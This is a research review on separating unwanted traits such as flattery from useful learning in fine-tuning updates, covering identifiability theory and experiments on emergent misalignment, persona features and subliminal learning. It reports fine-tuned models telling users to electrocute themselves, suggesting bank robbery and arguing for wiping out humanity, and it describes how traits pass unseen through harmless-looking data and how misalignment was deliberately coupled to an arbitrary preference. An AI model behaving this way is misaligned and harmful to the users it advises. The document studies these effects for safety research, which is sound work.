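*Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) uses a different form of this condition. Each source has its own auxiliary variable, and once that variable is known, the other sources and their variables must add no information about the source. This requirement is weaker than full independence between the source–variable pairs, but stronger than independence given a single shared variable. The paper illustrates it with a linear mixture of two signals that share a common cause, which ordinary ICA cannot separate properly.

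This could suit a developer who has a separate grader for each trait, such as one for flattery and another for correctness. Once the flattery score is known, the correctness score would have to add no information about how much flattery an answer teaches. A grader that confuses flattery with warmth might not meet this condition.

Another option is to infer the label, as *I Don't Need u* (2021) does by clustering the observations and using the clusters as labels. But clusters of training data could easily follow topics instead of dispositions, and a topic might not change the amount of flattery at all.

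*I Don't Need u* also notes that the theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues requires their method to have infinite data, an infinitely flexible model and the best possible solution to the training problem, as well as an assumption about the form of the model's estimates. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that neither this theorem nor the one by Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner gives a guarantee for a finite sample, a problem that *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) had already taken up. A developer with updates from fifty runs therefore can't use either of the two original theorems to determine whether fifty is enough.

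### Limits on how the sources mix

Another approach is to restrict f. When one source increases slightly, the observations move in some direction. Gresele and colleagues require the directions for different sources to be at right angles everywhere, though the sizes of the effects may vary from place to place. Their intuition comes from the cocktail party, where speakers do not normally choose their positions to suit the microphones or one another.

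Requiring the two directions to be at right angles rules out the answers from Darmois's construction. There, x₁ depends only on y₁, while x₂ can depend on both y₁ and y₂, so the directions have the form (a, b) and (0, d). They are at right angles only if bd = 0. Since f is invertible, d cannot be zero, so b would have to be zero. Then x₂ would not depend on y₁, and the observations would already have been independent.

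Ruling out these false answers may still leave others, and Forré notes that right angles alone are not known to give full identifiability. Requiring every direction to also have length one is too strict. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that f can then only be a rotation or reflection plus a constant shift, so the mixture is no longer nonlinear.

For training, the condition would mean that French and capitals always move the weights at right angles. Measurements can partly test this, but the angle depends partly on which weights are used to represent the same behaviour. In a network whose units output zero for negative inputs, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the behaviour unchanged. But it rescales the corresponding parts of any update, so two updates that were at right angles may no longer be.

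A different restriction limits which observations each source can affect. One version is structural sparsity, from *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022). It requires that, for every source, some set of observed variables has only that source in common. Suppose there are three traits and three measurements. The first measurement depends on traits 1 and 2, the second on traits 2 and 3, and the third on traits 1 and 3. Every measurement is a mixture, but only trait 1 affects both the first and third measurements. Likewise, only trait 2 affects both the first and second, and only trait 3 affects both the second and third.

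Zheng and colleagues prove that if the sources are independent and some technical conditions hold, the analyst can recover them up to order and an invertible transformation of each. The method looks for the mixing function with the fewest connections that still fits the data, because a solution that leaves the sources mixed usually needs more connections. The same idea can separate linear mixtures of Gaussian sources, because rotating the sources fills in zeros in the mixing matrix even though it leaves their distribution unchanged.

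The condition is hard to meet when there are only two traits. A measurement that depends on both does not help single out either one, so each trait must have a measurement that it alone affects. If there are only two measurements, each then depends on only one trait, and there is no mixture to separate.

Individual weights are probably poor measurements for this purpose, since fine-tuning usually changes nearly all the weights it is allowed to change, at least slightly. Behavioural tests might work better. For example, a model's score on an arithmetic test with a single correct answer may depend on its mathematical skill and hardly at all on its tendency to flatter. But a developer who can choose such tests already knows which traits to look for, and is in effect supplying labels.

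Restrictions on f can sometimes replace assumptions about the sources. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) reviews this line of work and cites a result that requires neither an auxiliary variable nor independent sources. Dropping the independence requirement would help with traits such as flattery and warmth, which tend to occur together in training data, but the developer would have to justify the restriction on f instead.

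Kivva and colleagues combined both kinds of assumption in 2022. They studied mixing functions made of linear pieces, with sources that follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions. Their basic result identifies the sources only up to a linear transformation and a shift, and separating them fully takes further assumptions. The analyst doesn't need to observe which Gaussian each observation came from, so hidden groups in the data partly replace labels.

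Hidden groups are easy to imagine in training data, which might combine code, conversation and mathematics. The other assumption, that the mixing function is piecewise linear, doesn't follow from the fact that many neural networks are built from linear pieces. Those pieces describe how a network turns an input into an output. The mixing function describes how training turns amounts of each trait into a change in the weights, and this process need not be piecewise linear even when the network is.

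## What pairs and contrasts can recover

A developer who wants to remove flattery from an update that also taught mathematics only needs to separate the wanted sources from the unwanted ones as two groups, even if algebra stays mixed with geometry. A group is block-identifiable if the data determine it as a whole, even if they don't separate its members. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma et al., 2021) proves that pairs of observations can be enough to make a group block-identifiable.

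### What stays the same across a pair

Their theorems are about image networks trained to give the same description to a picture and a copy that a program has cropped or distorted in colour. In the model, the original is x = f(c, s) and the altered copy is x̃ = f(c, s̃), where the content c is the same in both and the style s may change.

A function g block-identifies the content if g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h. The output then contains all the information about the content and depends on the style only through the content. Since h can be any invertible function, the individual content variables may still be mixed.

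The mixing function f must be smooth and invertible, and every combination of content and style must be possible. Each style variable has to change in some of the pairs, though it need not change alone, and its new values must cover a small region around its old value. The method also needs unlimited data and the right number of content variables. But the variables do not have to be independent, and style may depend on content, which would suit traits that tend to occur together.

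The proof for ordinary networks relies on training the network to make the descriptions of the two pictures in each pair as similar as possible and to spread the descriptions of different pictures as evenly as possible. A description that depended on style would differ within some pairs, which violates the first goal. The second goal prevents the network from giving every picture the same description and forces it to keep all of the content.

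The requirement about new values is easy to break. If flattery and emoji use fall by the same amount in every pair, the difference between their levels never changes within a pair. The network could then treat that difference as content, even though both traits are style. Von Kügelgen and colleagues warn that alterations to real images often change several properties together.

The choice of pairs also determines what counts as content and what counts as style. If each pair shows the same French answer in capitals and in lower case, French is content and capitals are style. The developer who wants warning signs in English could instead pair French and English answers that are both in capitals, which would make capitals the content and language the style. The pairs therefore specify what is unwanted, which cannot be determined from the weights alone.

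In simulations with five content and five style variables, the learned description predicted the content almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.98. It also predicted the style with an R² of 0.80 when style depended on content, compared with 0.07 when all the variables were independent. The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean the method failed, because even the true content would predict a style that depends on it. A developer who checked for leftover flattery by trying to predict it from the learned description could therefore get a false alarm.

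The results on rendered images of seven kinds of object were less consistent. A simple classifier could always identify the kind of object from the description when the researchers varied the hidden properties directly, but its score fell to 0.42 when they distorted only the colours of the finished image. Rotating the finished image was meant to change one property, but it also changed the object's position.

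Recovering the constant part does not determine what to subtract. If c is the useful learning and s is the flattery, the pair (c, s + c/2) has the correct constant part and loses no information, but its second member mixes flattery with mathematics. *Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision* (Lyu, Fu and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the constant and varying parts are independent. Under that assumption, it proves that a method can recover the constant part without enforcing independence, but its guarantee for the varying part requires the method to enforce it. That requirement rules out s + c/2, which depends on c. If flattery and mathematics are correlated in the data, the assumption is false and the guarantee does not apply.

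### Sparse Shift Autoencoders

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use pairs of texts to find individual concepts inside a language model. Their data are embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model, taken at the last token of the final layer. They assume that the model encodes concepts linearly:

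z = Ac

Here z is the embedding, c lists how much of each concept the text contains, and each column of A is the direction of one concept. For two texts, the difference between the embeddings is

z̃ − z = A(c̃ − c)

Subtracting the embeddings of two paired texts cancels any concept that is the same in both. This is useful because a model may encode far more concepts than the embedding has dimensions, in which case the matrix A, which maps concepts to embeddings, can't be inverted. Joshi and colleagues only need the columns of A for the concepts that change in at least one pair to be linearly independent. These columns form a smaller matrix, A_V, where V is the set of changing concepts.

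A Sparse Shift Autoencoder has a linear encoder that turns each difference into a short list of numbers and a linear decoder that rebuilds the difference from that list. Training minimises the reconstruction error while limiting the average number of nonzero entries in the list. In practice, the limit applies to the sum of the entries' absolute values, which is easier to optimise.

The first proposition covers the autoencoder without this limit. If the changes in the data span every direction in the space of changing concepts, the decoder recovers A_V L, where L is an unknown invertible matrix. This is recovery up to a linear transformation, and it isn't enough for changing one concept alone. Let a₁ be the direction for flattery and a₂ the direction for correctness. The decoder might return a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂, which can rebuild any difference perfectly:

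3a₁ + a₂ = 2(a₁ + a₂) + (a₁ − a₂)

A developer who subtracted a₁ + a₂ to reduce flattery would reduce correctness by the same amount. The flattery direction is half the sum of the two learned directions, but finding that out requires labelled pairs in which only one concept changes.

The second proposition adds the limit and sets it to the true average number of concepts that change per pair. If the changes are also diverse enough, L can only reorder and rescale the concepts, so each column of the decoder changes a single concept.

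To see why, suppose that a third of the pairs change only flattery, a third only correctness and a third both. Describing these changes with the true directions takes one, one and two nonzero entries, an average of 4/3. With a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂ instead, every kind of change takes two entries, apart from rare coincidences, so the average is 2, which exceeds the limit.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on embeddings from two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. They compared it with ordinary sparse autoencoders, which look for sparse features in embeddings instead of in their differences, and with linear probes trained on concept labels. The scores below are the average correlation between each recovered concept and the labelled concept it was matched to, so 1 is perfect.

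| Model and data | Sparse Shift Autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, language and gender | 0.890 | 0.839 | 0.856 |
| Gemma, two correlated concepts | 0.905 | 0.576 | 0.775 |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.776 |
| Gemma, sycophancy | 0.707 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Gemma, refusal | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.900 |
| Pythia, sycophancy | 0.430 | 0.493 | 0.983 |
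| Pythia, refusal | 0.478 | 0.455 | 0.567 |

The large advantage on correlated concepts comes from a test with single words, where each pair is a translation between English and either French or German. An English-to-French direction learned from words for occupations also worked on words for household objects. On sycophancy and refusal, which are closer to the dispositions a developer would want to remove, the labelled probe did much better on both models. For sycophancy in Pythia, even an ordinary sparse autoencoder scored higher.

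The theory also assumes that the encoder's list has exactly as many entries as there are changing concepts, a number nobody knows for real text. When Joshi and colleagues made the list longer, the identifiability score on the simplest language data fell from 0.99 to 0.76, but changing concepts with the learned directions became more accurate. A higher identifiability score therefore does not always mean better control. The researchers describe their evidence as preliminary and do not claim that their method is always better.

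### When traits change together

The second proposition requires that, for every concept k, the pairs that leave k unchanged must between them change every other concept. If S is the set of concepts that change in a pair, the condition is

⋃ {S : k ∉ S} = V \ {k}

In other words, for any two concepts, each must sometimes change while the other stays fixed.

The French chatbot fails this test because every example teaches both French and capitals. If the two always change in the same proportion, the data show only their combined direction, as with ICA. If the proportion varies, the data determine the plane containing both directions, but sparsity cannot identify the two directions within it. With only two traits, each must therefore change alone in some pairs.

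If only half of the condition holds, the method gives a partial answer. Let a_f and a_m be the directions for flattery and mathematics, and suppose that mathematics sometimes changes alone but flattery never does. The method then finds a_m, but it may return a_f + t·a_m, for any number t, instead of a_f. Subtracting that direction would also remove an unknown amount of mathematics.

If instead flattery sometimes changes alone but mathematics never does, the method finds the flattery direction a_f but may return a_m + t·a_f instead of a_m for mathematics. The developer then knows which direction to subtract but not how much. For example, if t = 1, a change of 3a_m + 2a_f is written as 3(a_m + a_f) − a_f, so the method estimates −1 units of flattery when the true amount is 2.

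With three traits, the condition can hold even if no trait changes alone. Suppose some pairs change traits 1 and 2, some change 1 and 3, and the rest change 2 and 3. The pairs that leave any one trait fixed change both of the others, so the condition holds.

The changes in traits 1 and 2 fill one plane, and the changes in traits 1 and 3 fill another. The planes meet in a line, which is the direction of trait 1. In a synthetic test with three concepts and at most two changes per pair, Joshi and colleagues' method scored 0.999 and an affine baseline scored 0.873. With ten concepts and up to seven changes per pair, they scored 0.993 and 0.769.

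The planes appear only if the proportions vary, so the proposition also requires the amounts of change to have a continuous distribution. If traits 1 and 2 always changed by equal amounts, their pairs would lie on a line instead of filling a plane. If the same were true of the other two combinations, the method could return a₁ + a₂, a₁ + a₃ and a₂ + a₃ as its three concepts. Each pair would then need one nonzero entry instead of two, so the limit on sparsity would favour the wrong answer.

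Some traits can stay mixed with each other but separate from the rest. *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) studies a related setting in which observed actions change hidden factors. It proves that, up to reordering, a true factor does not depend on a given learned factor if some action targets the first but not the second. If some actions change flattery and warmth together, and others change only mathematics, flattery and warmth may stay mixed with each other but not with mathematics. A developer who did not mind losing the warmth could remove both.

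Testing outputs cannot fully make up for missing diversity. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, study steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If J describes how small changes in the activations affect the output, and Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

So, to a first approximation, v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and behaviour alone can't show which one represents the trait.

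In tests of five traits on two models, adding a random direction at right angles to the steering vector changed the measured trait very little. Vectors extracted for the same trait by two methods also gave similar results, even when they pointed more than 90 degrees apart, but the similarity could also mean that neither vector had much effect.

### Training with and without the suspect data

A developer who suspects that one data source teaches flattery could train the same original model twice. One run includes the source, and the other replaces it with neutral text of the same length, so that both runs have the same number of steps. Using the same random seed reduces differences that have nothing to do with the source. The contrast is

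D = θ_with − θ_without

This is the logic of contrastive analysis, which *Moment Matching Deep Contrastive Latent Variable Models* (2022) describes for ordinary data. A target data set contains the variation of interest and irrelevant variation, while a background data set contains only the irrelevant variation. Without the background data, a model may miss the variation of interest if that variation is a small part of the total. *Toward the Identifiability of Comparative Deep Generative Models* (2024) develops identifiability theory for nonlinear versions of this method. Treating the two training runs as target and background is an inference from that work.

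D contains the whole effect of adding the source to that particular mix of data. If the source taught two units of flattery and one of mathematics, and these effects add linearly, then

D = 2a_f + a_m

Subtracting D from the weights of the first run gives the weights of the second, which the developer already has. This is a good result if the source taught nothing useful. If it also taught mathematics, the subtraction removes the mathematics too, and a single contrast contains no information about how to split D into the mathematics and the undesired disposition.

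The contrast also misses any flattery from other sources, because both runs learn it. And it can underestimate what the suspect source teaches. If the rest of the data teaches most of the same mathematics, leaving the source out barely changes the model's mathematical ability, so D contains little mathematics.

Several contrasts might separate the traits. Suppose one source teaches flattery and mathematics, another flattery and programming, and a third mathematics and programming. These are three overlapping pairs, so in principle the developer could find the direction for flattery without any data that teaches only flattery. But the developer would have to vary the proportions within each source, perhaps by training on different subsets of it, and every contrast requires at least one more training run. Differences in topic or length would again count as more traits.

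Such contrasts can also capture the topic of the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) compared the activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with those of the originals, averaging the difference over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. In a model that became broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice, the words most closely associated with the difference included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Adding the difference to the activations while the model wrote a joke made it write about high-growth stocks instead. A developer who subtracted this difference might therefore remove financial knowledge along with the bad advice.

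Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of this trace, so the clear signals from narrow fine-tuning may be a poor guide to what a contrast would show after ordinary training on mixed data.

A developer could look for the same problem before training. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes running the original model on every training example and averaging its activations. Adding this average to the model's activations on test questions is meant to predict the unintended behaviour that training would cause. However, the method assumes that the average contains both intended and unintended features, so it may warn of a disposition without separating it from the useful learning.

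### From activations to weights

Joshi and colleagues' theorem is about activations, so a developer who applied it to training updates would again have to assume that traits combine linearly in the weights. Earlier experiments on language models give some support to the paper's linearity assumption about embeddings, but they are not evidence for the same assumption about weights.

Results about activations do not automatically carry over to weights. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) considers a block of a network that adds a computed term F(x) to its input x, giving x + F(x). Fine-tuning the block changes only F(x), whereas steering after the block acts on the whole sum, and the paper proves that the two can therefore produce different functions. Even a perfectly recovered steering vector for flattery might have no exact equivalent among the weight changes a developer could subtract.

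*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares the weights of two versions of a coding model whose reinforcement learning led to different trade-offs between correctness and efficiency. The ten largest singular values accounted for only 10 to 19% of the variance in each layer's difference. The changes were also spread almost evenly across the layers.

When the researchers combined layers from the two versions, the middle half of the network accounted for the whole shift in the trade-off, and the first and last quarters had almost no effect. A large part of the difference between the two versions therefore had little to do with the behaviour that distinguished them, at least on the tests used.

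Comparing contrasts in weights directly with contrasts in activations could show how much of the theory is likely to carry over. But *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which looks for hidden triggers in fine-tuned models, notes that researchers had developed both kinds of method without ever comparing the two.

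## Experiments in which an unwanted trait arrives with other training

The separation theorems leave open how traits mix when someone trains a language model. Researchers have studied this by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples and then testing it for a trait that the examples never displayed.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws, such as overly loose file permissions, and no comments mentioning them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to make money fast and argued for wiping out humanity.

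Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. They measured it with eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) give the resulting rates as roughly 20% for GPT-4o, 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. Models fine-tuned on secure answers to the same requests did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the misalignment.

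Learning to write insecure code is hardly useful, though a company might want some to test a security scanner. But the problem has the same structure, because the model learned what the examples taught and also acquired something else. Ordinary fine-tuning did not teach the flaws alone in this experiment, though another kind of training might.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning-rate schedule while fine-tuning LoRA adapters on narrow data, looking for a run that behaved much better on general questions at a similar or lower training loss. They found none, but caution that their schedules may not have reached meaningfully different solutions.

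### OpenAI's persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect from training on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on bad car advice. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the model first suggested robbing a bank.

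Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and picked out 1,000 features whose activity had risen. They then added each one to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misbehaviour. Ten features produced misaligned answers when added to the original model and reduced such answers when subtracted from the fine-tuned models.

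Wang and colleagues named the most powerful feature "toxic persona" because it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. The researchers' explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, including some who give terrible advice. Strengthening such a character makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, which lowers the training penalty, but the model also acquires the character's other habits.

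This is a plausible account of why narrow training has broad effects. The steering experiments show that the feature influences behaviour, but not that it carries only the unwanted part of what the model learned. Subtracting the feature almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

The broad misbehaviour was surprisingly easy to reverse. Further fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code brought the insecure-code model's misalignment score down to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice brought it down to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so it mostly lost the broad misbehaviour but kept more of what it had learned from the insecure code. Retraining on health advice therefore separated the two at least partly, although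 tests like these can't show whether the misbehaviour was gone or only hidden.

Easy reversals need checking, however. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) retrained a misaligned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on safe financial advice, and it seemed to recover after only 40 examples. But they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. This doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result, which used different data, but it shows that a superficial difference between datasets can make a model's character appear to have changed.

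### Moving and removing a persona direction

GPT-4o's weights are private, so outside researchers cannot repeat OpenAI's experiments on it. Drake and Eberstadt worked with the open Qwen2.5 models, mainly the version with 32 billion weights. They computed a persona direction by averaging a model's activations over misaligned answers and subtracting the average over aligned ones.

They first tested whether the direction could cause misalignment by itself. They took it from one fine-tuned model and added it to the activations of another that shared only the original pretraining. It appeared to have a real but small effect. Across three training runs, the recipient gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time on average, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. On twenty questions not used to estimate the direction, the rates were 6.3% with the direction and 3.4% with random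 ones.

They then took a model they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice and deleted the part of its activations that lay along the persona direction. Misaligned answers fell from 21.4% to 9.8%, while deleting a random direction left the rate at around 22%. Deleting the persona direction in every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent. Deleting a persona direction taken from a model trained on insecure code did not help.

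A single direction accounted for roughly half of the misbehaviour in this model. That is far from clean separation, but it is a limit of this particular method. Targeting the direction is also not safe in every setting, since steering the medical model away from it during training made the misbehaviour more common.

The best evidence that an unwanted trait can be separated from the rest of what a model learns comes from a comparison of training methods. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the same instruction-following model on the same insecure code, once with a LoRA adapter and once by adjusting all the weights. Over four runs of each, the LoRA models gave misaligned answers 3.41% of the time and the fully fine-tuned models 0.34%, which was not clearly higher than the rate for models trained on secure code. Full fine-tuning did teach the model something, since its rate of insecure coding was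 near 11% at the end of training.

The fully fine-tuned models often answered general questions with code, which the scoring does not count as misaligned. This could have hidden some misalignment, but even among coherent answers in ordinary prose, the misaligned share stayed at or below 1.6%. For this model and dataset, then, a developer could teach the narrow behavior with almost no broad misalignment.

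Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens the existing persona, which takes less capacity. Consistent with this, the share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% with a rank-1 adapter to 1.3% at rank 64, though each rank was run only once. Full fine-tuning does not always prevent misalignment. When the training data was bad medical advice, it produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time, nearly as often as LoRA.

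### Subliminal learning

Emergent misalignment at least starts from training examples with something wrong in them. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, every example looks harmless. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
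2. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student", usually a copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists without the system prompt.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student model may name cats far more often than before, even though its training data contained only numbers. Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behaviour can spread in this way too.

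They also proved a theorem that helps to explain it. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and a small change d gives the teacher its trait. Let J describe how small changes in the weights affect the outputs on the training prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights change by

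Δ_student = η JᵀJd

To compare this with the teacher's change, take the dot product of the two:

d · Δ_student = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore has a positive component along the teacher's change, or a zero component if Jd = 0. If the teacher acquired the trait by a gradient step on some other penalty, the student's step tends to lower that penalty too. Both results hold whatever the training prompts are about.

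For example, a model might have two weights that start at zero. Its output on number prompts is w₁ + w₂, and its tendency to name cats is w₁. The teacher's weights move to (0.2, 0), so its output on number prompts becomes 0.2. A student that takes one training step with η = 0.5 moves to (0.1, 0.1). It now matches the teacher's numbers and has half of the teacher's new tendency to name cats. A shared starting point matters because the same step would have reduced this tendency in a student built differently, where the tendency was −w₁.

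The proof covers one small step, but Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested many steps in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. They then trained a student with the same starting weights on images of random noise, to match three extra outputs of the first network that had nothing to do with digits. The student reached 55.3% accuracy on digits, where guessing would give about 10%. Its gradient pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of the steps.

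Kitkana and Arora then removed that component from each step in which it appeared:

g_new = g − (g · t / ‖t‖²)t

Here g is the gradient for matching the teacher and t is the gradient for recognising digits. Accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%, while the student learned to match the extra outputs just as well. In the two-weight example, the same procedure would lead the student to (0, 0.2), which reproduces the teacher's numbers without making the student name cats more often. Both solutions fit the training data equally well, and ordinary gradient descent happens to reach the one that carries some of the trait. The trait could be separated from matching the teacher, but only because Kitkana and Arora had labelled digits from which to compute t.

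### What this means for filtering data

Filtering data by content cannot catch a trait that no example displays. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the numbers generated by a teacher model with random ones drawn at the same overall frequencies. Training on these lists still produced 40 to 92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models. If the signal lies partly in how often each number appears, no single list needs to contain anything suspicious. Developers would do better to check which model wrote the data and what traits that model has.

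Choosing a teacher with a different starting point should help, but it doesn't guarantee that traits won't transfer. Tang and colleagues found some transfer even between models with different starting weights and differently ordered pretraining data, though it was much weaker. Among the runs in which the student exceeded every control, the median increase in the probability of the target animal was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 35.3 when teacher and student began as the same model.

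The theorem also allows for cases where little of the trait passes to the student. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared ordinary and quantum neural networks, using teachers that had learned to confuse pictures of trousers and sandals. Students copied only the teacher's outputs on handwritten digits. Ordinary convolutional networks passed on essentially none of the confusion, because the weight changes that produced it barely affected the digit outputs (in the notation above, Jd was close to zero for those changes).

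In language models, the effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student model from a teacher with a preference for wolves. The student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the fine-tuning, and in 12.9% without that prompt, compared with 8.9% for the original model. They found no effect under full fine-tuning, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reported none in three models with seven or eight billion weights. Tang and colleagues found an effect under full fine-tuning, but in a model with 160 million weights. It is still unclear how much of this would occur in a large developer's own training.

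### Coupling and uncoupling traits on purpose

An experiment posted on an online forum deliberately tied an arbitrary preference, a love of owls, to misalignment. Its author fine-tuned a LoRA adapter on risky financial advice, froze it, and then trained the underlying weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training answers expressed the preference when the adapter was attached and were the model's ordinary answers when it was detached. The author then discarded the adapter.

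The resulting model behaved normally. But when the author fine-tuned it on the financial advice again, with a new adapter, it named owls as its favourite animal 91.7% of the time. With two other harmful datasets, the rates were 64.2% and 74.2%. Nobody could have predicted this by reading the financial advice, because what a model learns from a dataset depends partly on associations that earlier training put into its weights.

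The author used a similar method to weaken an existing association. Over five rounds, the author fine-tuned a new adapter on bad medical advice and then trained the underlying weights to keep giving the original model's answers on other subjects. The table gives misalignment rates for adapters trained on harmful advice before and after this treatment.

| Harmful training data | Broad misalignment | Misalignment within the domain |
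|---|---|---|
| Medical | 26% → 11% | 56% → 46% |
| Financial | 50.9% → 26% | 90.3% → 91.9% |
| Sports | 21.5% → 8.9% | 89.5% → 90.8% |

With the financial and sports data, the broad misbehaviour fell by about half or more while the narrow lesson remained intact. This is a small proof of concept on one model, but it suggests that training can change the link between the two.

Deliberately removing a behaviour can also have broad side effects. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models to stop refusing requests in one area, either cybersecurity or safety. The models also refused less often in unrelated areas such as bias. Complying with more requests is a weaker form of misalignment than volunteering malicious advice, so these results are not directly comparable with Betley and colleagues'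 rates.

Again, the wider loss of refusals could be separated from the intended one. Adding a small set of examples from the other affected areas to the training largely restored refusals there, while the model still refused less in the area Mushtaq and colleagues had targeted.

### How broad the misbehaviour is

Some researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is as broad as its name suggests. One standard test question is how to make a quick buck. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that when a model trained on risky financial advice answers this question recklessly, the answer is not really outside the training domain.

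In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the further a prompt was from that data, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning switches on a general evil persona.

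Fine-tuning on harmless data can also produce misaligned answers. Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned a model on aesthetic preferences and found that 5.88% of its coherent answers met the usual definition of misalignment. That is comparable to some published rates for models fine-tuned on deliberately bad code, so a low rate may reflect a general loosening of the model's safety training.

Domingues and colleagues designed a benchmark, EMERGE, that deals with several of these problems. It has 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour and excludes any item on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. For twelve of the thirteen harmful datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers. These models showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so neither the test questions nor fine-tuning on the subject can by itself explain the effect.

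This is a good reply to the complaint about in-domain answers, but it doesn't refute Li and colleagues. Questions about relationships and medicine cover different subjects, but both are requests for advice, and a model may represent them similarly. The misbehaviour can therefore spread to other subjects and still fade as prompts become less like the training data.

A misalignment direction found in a model trained on one dataset may be the wrong one to remove from a model trained on another. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an OLMo model on bad medical advice, after which 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

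## Whether harmful and useful updates point in different directions

Li and colleagues' results show that a misalignment direction in the activations may not carry over from one dataset to another. A developer could still hope that directions in the weights are more consistent. If harmful training always changed the weights in directions that useful training didn't, deleting those directions from an update would remove the harm and keep useful skills such as mathematics. Researchers can test this directly when they know which training runs were harmful. Splitting an update without any such runs for reference is much harder.

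### The idea of a safety subspace

Developers usually start from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They call the result an aligned model. The alignment update is the training update that turns the base model into the aligned model.

By 2024, several groups were using updates like this one as a guide to where a model stores its safety. Safe LoRA, a method from Hsu and colleagues, compares a fine-tuning update with the alignment update and, where the two are too dissimilar, projects the fine-tuning update onto the alignment update. Projecting an update onto some directions keeps only the part that lies along them, so projecting (3, 2) onto the first axis gives (3, 0). All the combinations of those directions form a subspace. Wei and colleagues, also in 2024, found sparse regions of the weights whose removal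 weakened a model's refusals.

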